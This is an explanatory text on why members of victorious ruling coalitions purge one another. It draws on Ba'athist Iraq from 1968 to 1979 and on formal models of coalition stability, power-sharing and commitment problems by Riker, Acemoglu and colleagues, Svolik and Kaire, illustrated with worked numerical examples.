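# Purges and Factional Splits Within Victorious Ruling Coalitions

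## What are ruling coalitions, purges and splits?

People who seize a government together often turn on one another once they hold it. Political scientists have studied this mostly in dictatorships, where a leader can dismiss, jail or kill a colleague without persuading voters or an independent judge. They ask which colleagues run the greatest risk, who removes them, and whether any arrangement among the winners can keep them safe. These questions also arise for artificial intelligence, since a few people might one day jointly control a decisive technology, and each would have to judge how safe he was from the others.

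### Iraq, 1968 to 1979

Most of what can happen to such a group happened in Iraq within eleven years. On 17 July 1968 members of the Baath Party, a socialist and Arab nationalist movement, joined other nationalist officers to overthrow President Abdul Rahman Arif. The Baathists needed allies because relying on their own strength would have meant a very long delay, according to the party's later account in *Revolutionary Iraq 1968-1973*, on the Marxists Internet Archive. Major Abd al-Razzaq al-Naif, one of those allies, became prime minister, and Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr, a Baathist brigadier, became president. Only seven of the 26 men in the new government were Baathists, according to the CIA's *Iraq Under Baath Rule, 1968–1976*, a 1976 research study. Two weeks later the Baathists staged a second coup, drove Naif into exile and kept the government for themselves.

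Three officers now held the top posts. Al-Bakr was both president and prime minister, Salih Mahdi Ammash ran the interior ministry and Hardan al-Tikriti ran defence. All three sat on the Revolutionary Command Council, the country's highest political authority, with two other generals, Hammad Shihab and Sadun Ghaydan. Saddam Hussein, a civilian party organiser and a relative of al-Bakr, had taken part in the coup, but how much he did is uncertain. CIA analysts wrote that he had helped to plan it. The political science paper *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) leaves him off its list of key plotters because he commanded no significant forces and played only a small supporting role. The list includes al-Tikriti, who led the soldiers that captured Arif's prime minister.

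In November 1969 ten civilian party leaders joined the council, and Saddam became its deputy chairman. Saddam and Ammash, an army officer, had engineered the change, which weakened the officers.

The council removed al-Tikriti first, stripping him of every military and civilian post on 15 October 1970 while he was on an official mission to Spain. Goldring and Matthews, drawing on biographies of Saddam, write that Saddam convinced al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was plotting a coup. The day after the dismissal, the American embassy in Beirut reported a different explanation, in a telegram in the State Department's *Dismissal of Hardan Tikriti* (1970). Observers in Beirut thought al-Bakr had made al-Tikriti a scapegoat to avoid an open fight with the party's civilian wing, which was furious that Iraqi troops in Jordan had stood by in September while the Jordanian army fought Palestinian guerrillas.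 The telegram relayed diplomatic gossip from another capital, but the two accounts are compatible. In both, al-Bakr gave up a powerful ally under pressure from Saddam's side. Al-Tikriti went into exile, and assassins killed him in Kuwait in 1971.

Ammash lost all his party and government positions that same year and went to Moscow as ambassador.

In June 1973, the head of public security, Nazim Kazzar, took Shihab and Ghaydan hostage and apparently meant to have al-Bakr assassinated. The plan failed, and Shihab died as Kazzar fled towards Iran. The government executed Kazzar and 35 others. The CIA could not work out whose bid for power this had been. Kazzar was Saddam's appointee and close friend, so Saddam may have been behind the plot, but he may also have been its target. Saddam gained from it. Al-Bakr put him in charge of that autumn's party elections, and over the following winter the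 regime "retired" 250 officers, mostly to make way for Saddam's supporters.

Al-Bakr resigned on 16 July 1979, and Saddam took over all his offices. Six days later, Saddam gathered about a hundred party members in a hall in Baghdad. The Conversation's *Saddam Hussein* (2019) describes how a senior Baathist who showed signs of torture confessed to a conspiracy and named his accomplices, and how guards led some fifty men out one by one as an official read the names. The remaining men shouted their loyalty, then were given guns and ordered to shoot their condemned colleagues, which made them complicit in the purge. Those arrested included five members of the Revolutionary Command Council. By 9 August, Gulf News was reporting that firing squads had executed 21 senior officials, including a deputy prime minister.

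### The terms, and some hard cases

| Term | Meaning | Example from Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling coalition | The people whose joint support keeps a government in power and who could remove its leader if they acted together | The officers and party leaders around al-Bakr |
| Victorious coalition | A ruling coalition that has recently taken power by revolution, civil war, coup or a similar contest | The Baathists and Naif's officers on 17 July 1968 |
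| Purge | The forced removal of a member from all positions of power, with or without prison, exile or death | Al-Tikriti in 1970 |
| Dismissal | Any removal of an official from the ruling group, including ordinary retirement and replacement | All the purges, and also al-Bakr's exit in 1979, even if he went willingly |
| Reshuffle | Moving an official to another post inside the ruling group | Ghaydan's move from the interior ministry to communications in 1974 |
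| Factional split | A division of the coalition into rival groups that try to exclude one another | The party's officers against its civilians, 1968 to 1973 |
| Personalization | The gradual transfer of power from the ruling coalition to its leader | Saddam's accumulation of control in the 1970s |

A ruling coalition is distinct from the official committee at the top of a regime. Researchers usually start from a committee because they can find out who sat on it. Goldring and Matthews, for example, identify each regime's main ruling body and treat its members as the ruling elite. This is a sensible shortcut, but it can mislead because a member may have no real power. In 1981, Amnesty International still described the Iraqi council as the country's highest political authority, but CIA analysts had concluded five years earlier that power came neither from the council nor from the cabinet or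 the party as such. Al-Bakr and Saddam exercised it directly, through their control of the party, the bureaucracy, the army and the secret police.

Scholars also disagree about what counts as a purge. Some require that the victim end up in jail or dead, while others include any dismissal or demotion, as Matthews explains in *Political purges and their importance for dictators*. The definition in the table falls between the two and is close to the one Goldring and Matthews use. They sort exits from a ruling body into six types: death in office, demotion, expulsion, forced resignation, voluntary resignation, and the end of the leader's rule, the regime or the body itself. In their main analysis, they count only expulsion as a purge, which means the member loses his seat and every other post that carries political power.

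Ammash is a borderline case under this definition because he kept an official job. "Purge" still seems a better word than "demotion" for his fall, since as ambassador in Moscow he commanded no troops in Baghdad and had no vote on the council.

Al-Bakr's departure is harder to classify because accounts of it differ. The Library of Congress's Country Studies describe a man worn down by illness and family tragedies who handed over more and more of his work and then resigned. Our Iraq's *Iraq Governing Systems* says Saddam forced him to announce a withdrawal for "health reasons". His departure was a retirement if the first account is right, but a bloodless purge if the second is. The two look much alike from outside, which is a persistent problem for anyone who counts purges. Goldring and Matthews address it by repeating their analysis with forced resignations included, but this still requires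 knowing which resignations were forced.

A factional split is a division among several people, whereas a purge is an action taken against one of them. Either can occur without the other. In Iraq they occurred together, and the factions kept changing. Al-Bakr, Saddam and Ammash first combined against al-Tikriti, and then al-Bakr and Saddam combined against Ammash. The CIA's analysts could find no real issue dividing the factions. Saddam favoured both war and negotiation with the Kurds, and Ammash reportedly both supported and opposed bringing the Communists into government. So a member could not protect himself by holding the right opinions, or even by having been on the winning side in the previous struggle.

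Personalization is slow, and outsiders tend to notice it late. Around the end of 1972, Saddam told the French ambassador that he could not settle a negotiation himself because Baath rule was collegial, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Interests Section in Baghdad to the Department of State*. This may have been an excuse, but the ambassador had never before seen him unsure of himself. According to the Country Studies, by 1977 Saddam controlled the party bureaus, the intelligence services, and ministers who under the constitution should have reported to President al-Bakr. Saddam was still al-Bakr's deputy, and he took over the president's titles in July 1979.

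### Replacing a regime and replacing a leader

The word "coup" covers two different events. A regime change coup replaces the whole ruling group. What political scientists call a leader reshuffling coup removes the leader but leaves the rest of the regime in place, and is unrelated to a "reshuffle" as defined in the table. Iraq's coup of 17 July 1968 was a regime change coup. Saddam's takeover in 1979 involved no troops storming the palace, but it had the result of a leader reshuffling coup, because the leader changed while the party, council and constitution stayed the same.

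After a regime change, the winners have to divide every important post among themselves without a settled ranking, and the new leader faces powerful colleagues who have only just arrived. A man who merely replaces the previous leader inherits most of his colleagues along with the office. Regime change is not rare. Goldring and Matthews count 147 dictators who came to power through regime-change coups between 1946 and 2020, 93 by displacing another autocracy and 54 by overthrowing a democracy.

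The second Iraqi coup, on 30 July 1968, fits neither description well. Al-Bakr remained president, but the coalition shrank because one part of it threw out the other. This split and purge came within two weeks of the coalition's victory.

### Why promises between rulers are weak

Suppose that al-Bakr had promised al-Tikriti in August 1968 that he would never remove him, and had meant it. Two years later al-Bakr had reason to break the promise, and al-Tikriti could not have taken him to court over it. This is a commitment problem, in which one side does not believe the other's promise because the other will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Business partners can rely on contracts because courts enforce them, but no court can hold the rulers of a dictatorship to their promises. In the summer of 1979, before a special tribunal of seven men had tried the accused Baathists,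 Iraqi officials were already telling a Beirut newspaper that the five council members would probably be executed, according to a Reuters report in *The Press*, *Arrests indicate big struggle for power in Iraq* (1979).

Writing the promise down does not solve this problem. When the commanders of Chile's armed forces took power in 1973, they agreed to rotate the chairmanship of their junta and to decide everything unanimously. Augusto Pinochet, the army chief, was the first chairman and used the position to make the others give up rotation and accept majority rule.

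Al-Tikriti, in turn, could not prove that he would never move against al-Bakr, and he had just helped overthrow one president. Each man's promise therefore needed other backing, such as soldiers or loyal subordinates who would make betrayal dangerous. The political scientist Milan Svolik built his theory of dictatorship around the question of when that backing is strong enough.

### What it means to survive

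Surviving a split can mean keeping one's office, keeping one's liberty and property, or staying alive. A person may survive in one sense but not another. Ammash lost his office and became an ambassador. Al-Tikriti was removed from office, then exiled, and was killed a year later. Shihab died without having been purged, since he was still minister of defence when Kazzar took him hostage.

Matthews treats a purge as two decisions. The dictator first chooses whether to demote his target or expel him from every post. After an expulsion, the dictator chooses whether to leave the target free, exile him, imprison him or kill him. (Matthews has no separate category for confiscating property, which can matter a good deal to the victim.) Years can pass between the two decisions. King Salman of Saudi Arabia dismissed his crown prince, Muhammad bin Nayef, from all official positions in 2017, but bin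 Nayef was arrested and charged with treason only in March 2020. An official who is left free after his expulsion may therefore still be punished later, when he no longer has the troops or the ministry that might have protected him.

Imprisonment was the most common fate of purged elites in 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020, according to a study that Goldring and Matthews summarise in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*. They suggest that a prisoner cannot easily plot revenge, while an execution would make surviving colleagues think that none of them is safe. How often coalition members lose their posts is therefore a poor guide to how often they die.

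The survival of the regime is a separate matter. Geddes, Wright and Frantz describe three possible outcomes when an autocratic leader loses power in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*. Elected leaders may replace the whole ruling group, a different group may replace it with a new autocracy, or someone from inside the group may take over, in which case the regime persists. The third happened in Iraq in 1979, and the Baath regime born in 1968 lasted until the American-led invasion of 2003. By August 1979, however, only one of the five generals on its first council was still a member. Al-Bakr had purged al-Tikriti and Ammash, Shihab had died as Kazzar's hostage, and al-Bakr himself had resigned.

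What helps a regime last may be bad for the people in it. In *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz found that personalization makes military-led regimes more durable and party-led regimes less so. A general in a junta could therefore lose the means to resist a purge while his regime became more secure. The finding is a tendency with exceptions, since the party-led Baath regime survived for more than two decades after it was personalized. Members of either kind of regime cannot judge their own safety by the strength of their government.

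## Why would allies who won together turn on each other?

In July 1968 the Baathists needed Naif's officers to take Baghdad, and two weeks later the Baathists forced them out. The fight was over and the new government could do without the officers, though they had become no more hostile and no less useful in a fight. Six years earlier, the American political scientist William Riker had published a theory of why winners would discard their allies.

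### Riker's size principle

Riker treated politics as a zero-sum game, in which everything the winners gain comes from the losers. An extra ally makes victory more likely, but he also takes a share of the spoils and leaves one fewer loser to take them from. Once a coalition is sure of winning, another member only leaves less for the others. Gianluca Damiani (2026) recounts in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* that Riker concluded people build coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger", which he called the size principle.

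A five-player game from the later debate about Riker's theory shows the arithmetic. Damiani describes that debate in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, another chapter of the same book.

| Winning coalition | Total winnings | Each winner gets | Each loser pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five players | 0 | 0 | (no losers) |
| Four players | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Three players | 30 | 10 | 15 |

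A coalition that includes everyone is worthless because it has nobody to take from. In a coalition of four, any three members can double their winnings by expelling the fourth.

Riker assumed that players have perfect information, though he knew that they often don't. In one of his examples, 101 people vote. Two blocs have 48 loyal members each, and five people are uncommitted. Either bloc needs only three of the five, but it cannot be sure who will accept, so Riker argued that it should make offers to four or five. Uncertainty therefore makes coalitions larger than necessary. People planning a coup are usually very uncertain about who will turn up, which gives them reason to recruit more allies than they need. After they win, they can count their supporters, and some will be surplus.

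Riker's evidence was historical. The Federalists, one of the first two American parties, virtually disappeared after the War of 1812, leaving nearly every politician in the rival Democratic-Republican party. When Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, he led a coalition with hardly anyone left to beat. Riker argued that Jackson deliberately drove members out and picked fights with those who opposed him until he had a smaller coalition that was worth something.

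Total war was an even clearer case for Riker. A complete victory removes the losers, so a coalition that was just large enough to win now contains everyone who matters. He concluded from the diplomacy after the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars that such coalitions soon break up. James W. Davis, in *Victims of Success*, a report on a NATO research fellowship, reexamined the victorious great-power coalitions from 1814 to 1945 and disagreed. He found that only the breakup after the Second World War fitted the usual argument that allies fall out over the spoils or because they have only each other left to fear, and it fitted only partly. Where disputes after a victory did break an alliance, they were political or ideological, and often concerned the principles of the peace. These findings suggest that having surplus allies isn't enough to break a coalition, but they don't refute Riker's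 reasoning about ruling groups, because states can leave an alliance and carry on, which a purged minister usually cannot.

The theory also had internal problems. In 1971 the political scientist Robert Butterworth pointed out that a member facing expulsion has a lot to lose. In the five-player game, he would go from winning 5 to losing 15, while each of the other three would gain only 5 by expelling him. He could therefore pay each of them 6 to let him stay. They would then win 11 each instead of 10, and he would lose 13 instead of 15.

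Riker replied that this gave three players 33 between them, although the rules allow a coalition of three only 30. Richard McKelvey and Richard D. Smith made a better objection in an unpublished 1975 paper. They required that no subgroup of a coalition be able to do better by itself. The player who pays and any two of his colleagues hold only 9 between them (11 + 11 − 13), and those three could win 30 by expelling the fourth. So the coalition of four would break up anyway, though the player expelled might be one of those who took the money.

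A coalition of three is not secure either. The two losers can offer one of the winners 12 to change sides and still take 9 each. Kenneth Shepsle, who studied the same game in 1974, concluded that forces push winning coalitions towards the minimum size but do not keep them there. Russell Hardin argued in *Hollow Victory* (1976) that Riker's proof was inadequate and that the principle held only for a very restricted class of games.

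Riker used cooperative game theory, in which players can make binding agreements. Butterworth's argument that a threatened member can bribe his colleagues to let him stay relies on the same assumption. But in Baghdad, the colleagues could have taken the money and expelled him the following week.

### A model in which nobody can promise anything

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, asked what happens when members cannot rely on such deals. The three economists published a revised version in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. Their model has a few simple rules:

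1. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and everyone knows how much. It could stand for troops, weapons or loyal subordinates. A group's power is the sum of its members' power.
2. A subgroup can remove everyone else if it holds more than a share α (alpha) of the coalition's total power. With α = 1/2, it needs more than half.
3. Those who lose get nothing and never return. The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each of them wants to share with as little other power as possible.
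4. Nobody can commit himself not to remove the others later. After each removal, the survivors face the same choice again, and the threshold now applies to their own smaller total.
5. The process stops at a self-enforcing coalition, meaning one that no subgroup is both able and willing to take over by removing the others. A subgroup is willing only if it would itself be self-enforcing afterwards.

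One can apply the last rule without circularity by starting with the smallest groups. A person who rules alone is self-enforcing, since nobody is left to remove him. That determines which pairs are self-enforcing, which in turn determines which groups of three are, and so on. If several self-enforcing subgroups are strong enough to take over, the one with the least total power does. Any two of them must have a member in common, because each holds more than half the power, and that member gets a bigger share in the one with less total power.

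The economists also modelled the bargaining, in which members propose who should stay and then vote. Rational members end up with the same coalition, and they reach it in a single step because everyone can foresee what would follow each removal.

The allies in this model are neither paranoid nor hiding anything. In their survey *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) point out that many models of coalition formation work just as well when everyone is perfectly informed. A purge can therefore happen without a suspicious leader or a real plot, although either might make one more likely.

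### Who goes and who stays

In these examples α is 1/2, and each member's name is his power, so "member 5" has a power of 5.

If a coalition has two members, with power 4 and 5, the stronger holds more than half of their combined power of 9, so he removes the weaker. The same happens in any pair unless the two are exactly equal.

Adding member 3 brings the total to 12, so removing anyone takes more than 6. No member has that much alone, but any two do. If member 5 proposes that he and member 4 remove member 3, member 4 should refuse, because member 5 would then be strong enough to remove him next. The weaker partner in any pair has the same problem, so all three stay. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expected three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

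In a coalition whose four members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, a group needs more than 11 of the total 22 to remove the others. The strongest member falls just short on his own. The other three have 12 together and form a stable group, so they remove him. He could offer one of them a larger share of the spoils, but none of them can believe the offer, because he would have more than half the power in any smaller group that included him and could then remove his new partners. The fall of Lavrenti Beria, the powerful Soviet security chief whose colleagues arrested him in 1953, looks rather like this case.

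In a coalition whose members have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, a group needs more than 11.5, half the total, to remove the others. Members 2, 4 and 7 have 13 together, so they could remove member 10. But member 7 would then outweigh the other two and rule alone, so members 2 and 4 won't join him. Instead, members 4, 7 and 10 remove member 2. The remaining trio is stable because member 10 has slightly less than half of their combined 21 and can't outweigh the other two.

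When the members' powers are **3, 4, 5, 10 and 20**, all five stay. The total is 42, so member 20 needs more than 21 to rule alone and falls just short. The other four have 22 between them and could remove him, but members 3, 4 and 5 would then remove member 10, as in the first of these cases, so member 10 won't take part. If any one of the four weaker members were removed, the remaining three would have at most 19, and member 20 would end up ruling alone.

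This result is very different from Riker's. Members 3 and 20 already have a majority, so the other three are surplus in Riker's sense. Yet those three are safe, because member 3 needs them: he could not survive alone with member 20.

In general, a coalition is safe only while every smaller group strong enough to take it over would itself break up. The potential plotters leave their colleagues alone because they fear one another. Weakness doesn't reliably protect anyone, and neither does strength, since member 10 is the victim in one case and a survivor in another.

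A coalition's stability also depends on how many members it has. When their powers are nearly but not exactly equal, the only stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each twice the previous one plus one. A group of three is stable because any two who expelled the third would then split. A group of four is unstable because any three can expel the fourth and then stop. Groups of five and six have the same weakness. In a group of seven, it takes at least four to win, but groups of four, five and six are unstable, so all seven are safe. Adding a fourth member to a junta of three near-equals therefore makes it less stable, and a member can't judge his safety just by whether the group is large or small.

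### Why a higher threshold can hurt

Requiring more than a bare majority of power to remove someone can backfire, even though it is an obvious way to protect members. Members 3, 4 and 5, for example, were all safe at α = 1/2. If the threshold rises to 0.6, removing one of the three takes more than 7.2, and members 4 and 5 together have 9. Once member 3 is gone, removing one of the remaining two would take more than 5.4, which member 5 doesn't have, so member 4 is no longer afraid of him. The stricter threshold has made the pair stable, so they remove member 3.

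Applying the same rules at other thresholds gives an erratic pattern:

| Threshold α | Stable pairs that could remove the third member | Who goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | None | Nobody |
| 0.575 | 3 and 4; 4 and 5 | Member 5 |
| 0.60 | 4 and 5 | Member 3 |
| 0.65 | 3 and 5; 4 and 5 | Member 4 |
| 0.70 | 4 and 5 | Member 3 |
| 0.75 | None | Nobody |

Any of the three can be the victim, depending on the threshold. At 0.75 or higher, all three are safe again because no pair is strong enough to remove the third. At the lower thresholds where purges occur, two members can together remove the third, but neither is then strong enough to remove the other.

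The model's threshold describes what a group can actually do by force, so writing a larger majority into a junta's rules need not change it. Changing the balance of force might work better, for example by dividing the capital's garrison among several commanders. But the table suggests a moderate change could be worse than none.

### How far to trust the model

Even a small error in judging a colleague's power can be fatal. Suppose four members believe their powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10, but the strongest man's power is really 12. The total is then 25, and all four are safe because he has less than half. Members 4 and 7 don't know this, so they help him remove member 2. That leaves a total of 23, of which he has more than half, and he removes them as well. Real plotters have to guess these numbers, since nobody knows how many soldiers will obey an order until someone gives it. Cautious members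 might therefore put up with a colleague whom the model predicts they would expel.

Power also changes over time, which may partly explain why the model fits Iraq badly. Counting only al-Bakr, Saddam, Ammash and al-Tikriti, the group fell from four to three in 1970 and to two in 1971. Al-Bakr and Saddam then lasted as a pair until 1979. Under the model, the group should have shrunk to its final coalition in one step, and two men of unequal power should not have lasted eight years together. Saddam was building up the party organisation and the secret police throughout this period, so a colleague who was safe one year may not have been safe the next. New weapons can shift power in the same way, and AI might too.

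The model also assumes that losers never come back, which matters because real exiles sometimes do. Egorov and Sonin list possible violent comebacks among the reasons a dictatorship's history affects its later politics. If an ousted official can return with an army, expelling him becomes less attractive, or killing him becomes more so. Al-Tikriti was already in exile when assassins shot him in Kuwait.

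The model leaves out loyalty, friendship and belief. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that their survey excludes emotions, religion and culture, which may still be important. Al-Bakr and Saddam were relatives, which may have helped an unstable pair last. Hatred could break up a trio that the model predicts would hold. The omission probably matters more in some cases than in others. The CIA's analysts could find no issue that divided the Iraqi factions, so leaving out ideology may matter little there, but ideology was the main cause of the quarrels in the alliances that Davis studied.

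These problems weaken the exact predictions more than the central idea. One can doubt that anyone in Baghdad had a power of 4 and still think a minister should ask who would be purged after his rival. Egorov and Sonin also report research suggesting that in many dictatorships no single man rules without limits, and that factions coexist because none can defeat the others.

### Do juntas end in one-man rule?

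The examples above show that a junta need not shrink until one man rules, contrary to what the economist Gordon Tullock expected in *Autocracy* (1987). Members 3, 4 and 5 can stay together as long as their powers don't change. But powers do change, and a coalition that was stable before a change may not survive it.

In a short sequel, *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), the three economists argued that whether Tullock's conjecture holds depends partly on how much members care about the future. An impatient member will agree to a removal that raises his share now. A patient member also considers what the smaller coalition might become, so he may keep a colleague he could profit from removing today.

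Suppose a coalition has members 2, 4, 7 and 10, each numbered by his power, who divide the spoils in proportion to it. Expelling member 2 would raise member 4's share from about 17 to 19 per cent, and member 7's from about 30 to 33 per cent. But suppose members 4 and 7 also expect that member 10's power may grow to 12 in a few years. If member 2 is still there when that happens, the three weaker men have a combined power of 13 and the coalition holds. If he has gone, members 4 and 7 have only 11, and they lose everything. So if they are patient enough, and think the growth likely enough, they should keep member 2 as insurance and accept slightly smaller shares.

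This works only if members 4 and 7 both hold out, because member 10 needs more than 11.5 to remove member 2 and the help of either man is enough. If member 4 is old or badly in debt, he may take his extra two per cent now, and member 7 cannot stop him.

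## Why can a leader and his allies not trust each other to share power?

In the last example, member 10's colleagues could only guess whether his power would grow from 10 to 12. Real leaders usually try to increase their power. The chairman of a junta can fill vacancies, read the intelligence reports first and choose who guards the palace, each of which can make him harder to remove. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, built a theory of dictatorship on this temptation to use the leader's position to gain power at his allies' expense. The allies can try to deter him by threatening a coup, but this is difficult because they see only some of what he does and a coup may fail.

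### What the leader takes and what his allies see

A simplified version of the theory, with invented numbers, shows how these parts fit together. It treats the allies as one player and assumes that everyone looks only a year ahead.

1. The leader holds a share b of the regime's power and takes the same share of its spoils. The spoils are worth 100 a year and b starts at 50, so the allies also get 50.
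2. Each year, the leader either respects this division or secretly takes another 10.
3. The allies cannot see which he did. They may see a worrying sign, such as the unexplained transfer of a garrison commander. A sign appears with probability p = 0.6 if he has grabbed power, and q = 0.2 if he hasn't.
4. After a sign, the allies either accept the situation or attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability s = 0.6. Success is worth 75 to them, since fighting destroys some of the spoils, and it leaves the leader with nothing. If the coup fails, the allies get nothing and the leader keeps what he has.

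A coup is worth 0.6 × 75 = 45 to the allies. Doing nothing is worth 50 if the leader has not grabbed power and 40 if he has, so they should attempt a coup only if they think the chance of a power grab is at least 50%.

If the leader never grabbed power, every sign would be a false alarm. The allies would learn to ignore them, and then he could take what he liked. If he grabbed power every year, they would strike at every sign, and he would do better to behave. The equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, lies in between. The leader grabs power in one year out of four. Over a hundred years that produces 15 true alarms and 15 false ones, which leaves the allies exactly undecided. They strike after a proportion c of the signs, just often enough to leave him undecided too:

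b(1 − qcs) = (b + 10)(1 − pcs)

The left side is what he can expect if he behaves, and the right side is what he can expect if he doesn't. With these numbers, c is about 0.64.

Half of the coups in this example are aimed at a leader who has not grabbed any power that year. Such a leader still has about an 8 per cent chance of losing office each year, compared with 23 per cent if he does grab power. He cannot prove that he hasn't, because a leader who had would say the same things. The allies can't safely promise to ignore false alarms either, since they don't know which ones are false. So even a leader who is content with half the spoils has a reason to want more than half the power, because it would protect him from his allies' mistakes.

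### From contested to established dictatorship

Suppose the allies miss a power grab, or try to punish it and fail. The leader now has 60 and they have 40. He also has more loyal officers than before, so a coup is less likely to succeed.

| Leader's share | Chance that a coup succeeds | Value of a coup to the allies | Allies' share if he behaves | Allies' share if he takes 10 more | When they would strike after a sign |
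|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 45 | 50 | 40 | If a power grab is at least 50% likely |
| 60 | 44% | 33 | 40 | 30 | If a power grab is at least 70% likely |
| 70 | 24% | 18 | 30 | 20 | Never |

At 60, the allies need stronger evidence before they act, so the leader grabs power in about 44 per cent of years. At 70, they would not act even if he announced his power grab, because they would rather accept a smaller share than face probable defeat. He can then keep taking more as long as the odds of a successful coup keep falling.

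In the first two rows, the allies can still credibly threaten the leader, meaning they would actually want to carry out the threat. Svolik calls this a contested dictatorship. In the last row they cannot, and he calls this an established dictatorship. A couple of successful power grabs, perhaps years apart, are enough to take a leader from a contested dictatorship to an established one, even if he never wins a battle or changes the constitution.

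Allies who looked further ahead would strike sooner, because they would count every later year of smaller shares and worse odds of a successful coup. A leader who looked further ahead would also see more to lose from a coup, so foresight doesn't clearly help one side. It does give the allies good reason to resist the leader's early steps to take more power, when a coup is most likely to work but each grievance looks smallest.

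The theory also explains why a leader's risk of removal falls the longer he stays in office. Suppose a thousand leaders start at 50 and follow these rules, moving up a row whenever they grab power and survive. Their average risk of removal is about 12 per cent in the first year, 8 per cent in the fifth and 2 per cent in the tenth. About 490 of them are still in office at the start of the tenth year, and about 415 of those are established. Lasting longer makes a leader safer only if he has gathered power in that time, so one who is still at 50 is in as much danger as on his first day.

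This decline would also appear if no leader gained any power. Some leaders start out much stronger than others, and if the weak ones fall early, the survivors will look safer as a group. Svolik's theory predicts a falling risk of removal, but finding one isn't enough to confirm the theory.

Joseph Stalin is the classic case of a leader who went from sharing power to ruling alone. *And Then There Was One!*, a chapter in Svolik's (2012) book on authoritarian politics, describes how he began as a minor figure among more famous revolutionaries, gradually defeated his actual and potential rivals, and finally brought the main Soviet institutions under his personal authority. The chapter quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who remarked that supreme authority in the Soviet Union took only two forms, oligarchy and dictatorship, and that dictatorship existed only under Stalin. Stalin's successors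 held the same offices but lacked his immunity from removal, and Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out in 1964.

Iraq fits Svolik's account less well because President al-Bakr's deputy gathered the power, which left al-Bakr in the position Svolik gives to the allies. A worried member of a ruling coalition should probably watch whoever controls appointments and the police, whatever their rank.

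### Cheating allies one at a time

A leader may also be able to rob one ally without the others knowing. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) presents a small model of this problem, based on work by the economist Roger Myerson. In the model, a leader faces two challenges in succession and needs help from two notables, or powerful supporters. He is certain to survive a challenge if both help, survives with probability λ if only one does, and loses power if neither does.

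A notable loses c each time he helps the leader and gains r if the leader survives both challenges. If c is 3 and r is 4, a notable who helps twice loses 6 and gains only 4, so the leader must pay him at least 2 to make helping worthwhile. But the leader pays only after the first challenge, when the notables have already helped him, and nobody can force him to keep his word.

Suppose a leader values his own survival at 5 and owes each of two notables 2. If he pays both, he keeps 1. If he pays only one, the other will desert him, but the one he paid doesn't know this and helps again. The leader then expects 5λ − 2, where λ is his chance of surviving with only one notable's help. This is more than 1 whenever λ is above 0.6, so a leader with λ = 0.7 will cheat one of them. Since either could be the victim, neither has good reason to help him in the first place.

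If the notables could see each other's payments, they could agree to desert together as soon as the leader cheated either of them, so he would pay both. This is the argument for councils and parties that bring a leader's behaviour into the open. But this openness changes the outcome only when the leader's strength is between 0.6 and 0.75. Below 0.6, he needs both men so badly that he keeps his promise anyway. Above 0.75, each notable would rather help him against the second challenge than see him fall, even if he has cheated them both, so they gain nothing from seeing each other's payments.

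In both models, a leader becomes less trustworthy as he becomes stronger, even if his character does not change. Al-Bakr's promises to his fellow officers would have been most credible in July 1968, when he still needed their support to hold Baghdad.

### Why the allies do not act together

The first model treated the allies as one player, which overstated their ability to act together. Suppose there are ten allies, and each would gain 5 if somebody stopped the leader. Whoever confronts him first loses 20, mostly from the risk of prison or death. Together they would gain 50 and lose 20, but the man who goes first gains only 5 and loses 20, so each would prefer that one of the other nine do it. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from a common effort while leaving the burden to others.

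If ten men shared the risk by acting at once, each might expect to lose 2, well below the gain. But one of them would first have to approach the other nine, and any of them could report him to the leader in return for a promotion, so proposing the plan is about as dangerous as being the first to act.

Outside observers can easily confuse free riding with mutual distrust, because in both cases the allies do nothing while the leader grows stronger. A free rider expects to be safe if the leader falls but wants someone else to take the risk of removing him, whereas a distrustful ally fears what his colleagues would do to him after they won.

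Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, puts more weight on distrust. He argues that allies need two things to restrain a dictator. They must hold positions that give them supporters and resources of their own, which he calls power-sharing, and they must be cohesive, meaning that the regime contains few distinct interests. He combines them in a formula:

capacity for collective action = power-sharing + (cohesion × power-sharing)

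Power-sharing and cohesion are each measured from 0 to 1. Allies with 0.8 for power-sharing and 0.1 for cohesion score 0.88 for the danger they pose to the leader, while allies with 0.5 and 0.9 score 0.95. The second group is more dangerous even though it has less power. Cohesion is useless without any power, however. Kaire's example is North Korea, where nearly everyone who matters belongs to one party but the leader shares very little power with them.

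Divided allies struggle to learn what the others want because admitting disloyalty is dangerous. Officers who never meet party officials in private may not learn that both groups want the leader gone. Even if they do, they must agree on who will rule afterwards, and nobody can enforce that agreement. The weaker faction expects the stronger to take everything, so it may be safer with the dictator it knows. The stronger faction suspects that the dictator can win over the weaker one by offering it little. Kaire cites Uzbekistan, where members of rival ethnic groups in the ruling coalition distrusted each other too much to resist as the president dismantled their power-sharing arrangements.

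This lets a leader weaken his existing allies without removing any of them, by bringing in new ones. Miguel de la Madrid, president of Mexico in the 1980s, recalled that his power kept growing once the regime had admitted new political forces, because the old guard realised it was no longer indispensable. The civilians who joined Iraq's Revolutionary Command Council in 1969 weakened its officers in much the same way.

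Kaire's argument best explains why a large and divided elite can be powerless even though its members hold office. It also complicates the previous chapter's account of self-enforcing coalitions, in which any group with enough combined power could act as soon as its members wanted to. In practice, the members must first find out that they share this aim.

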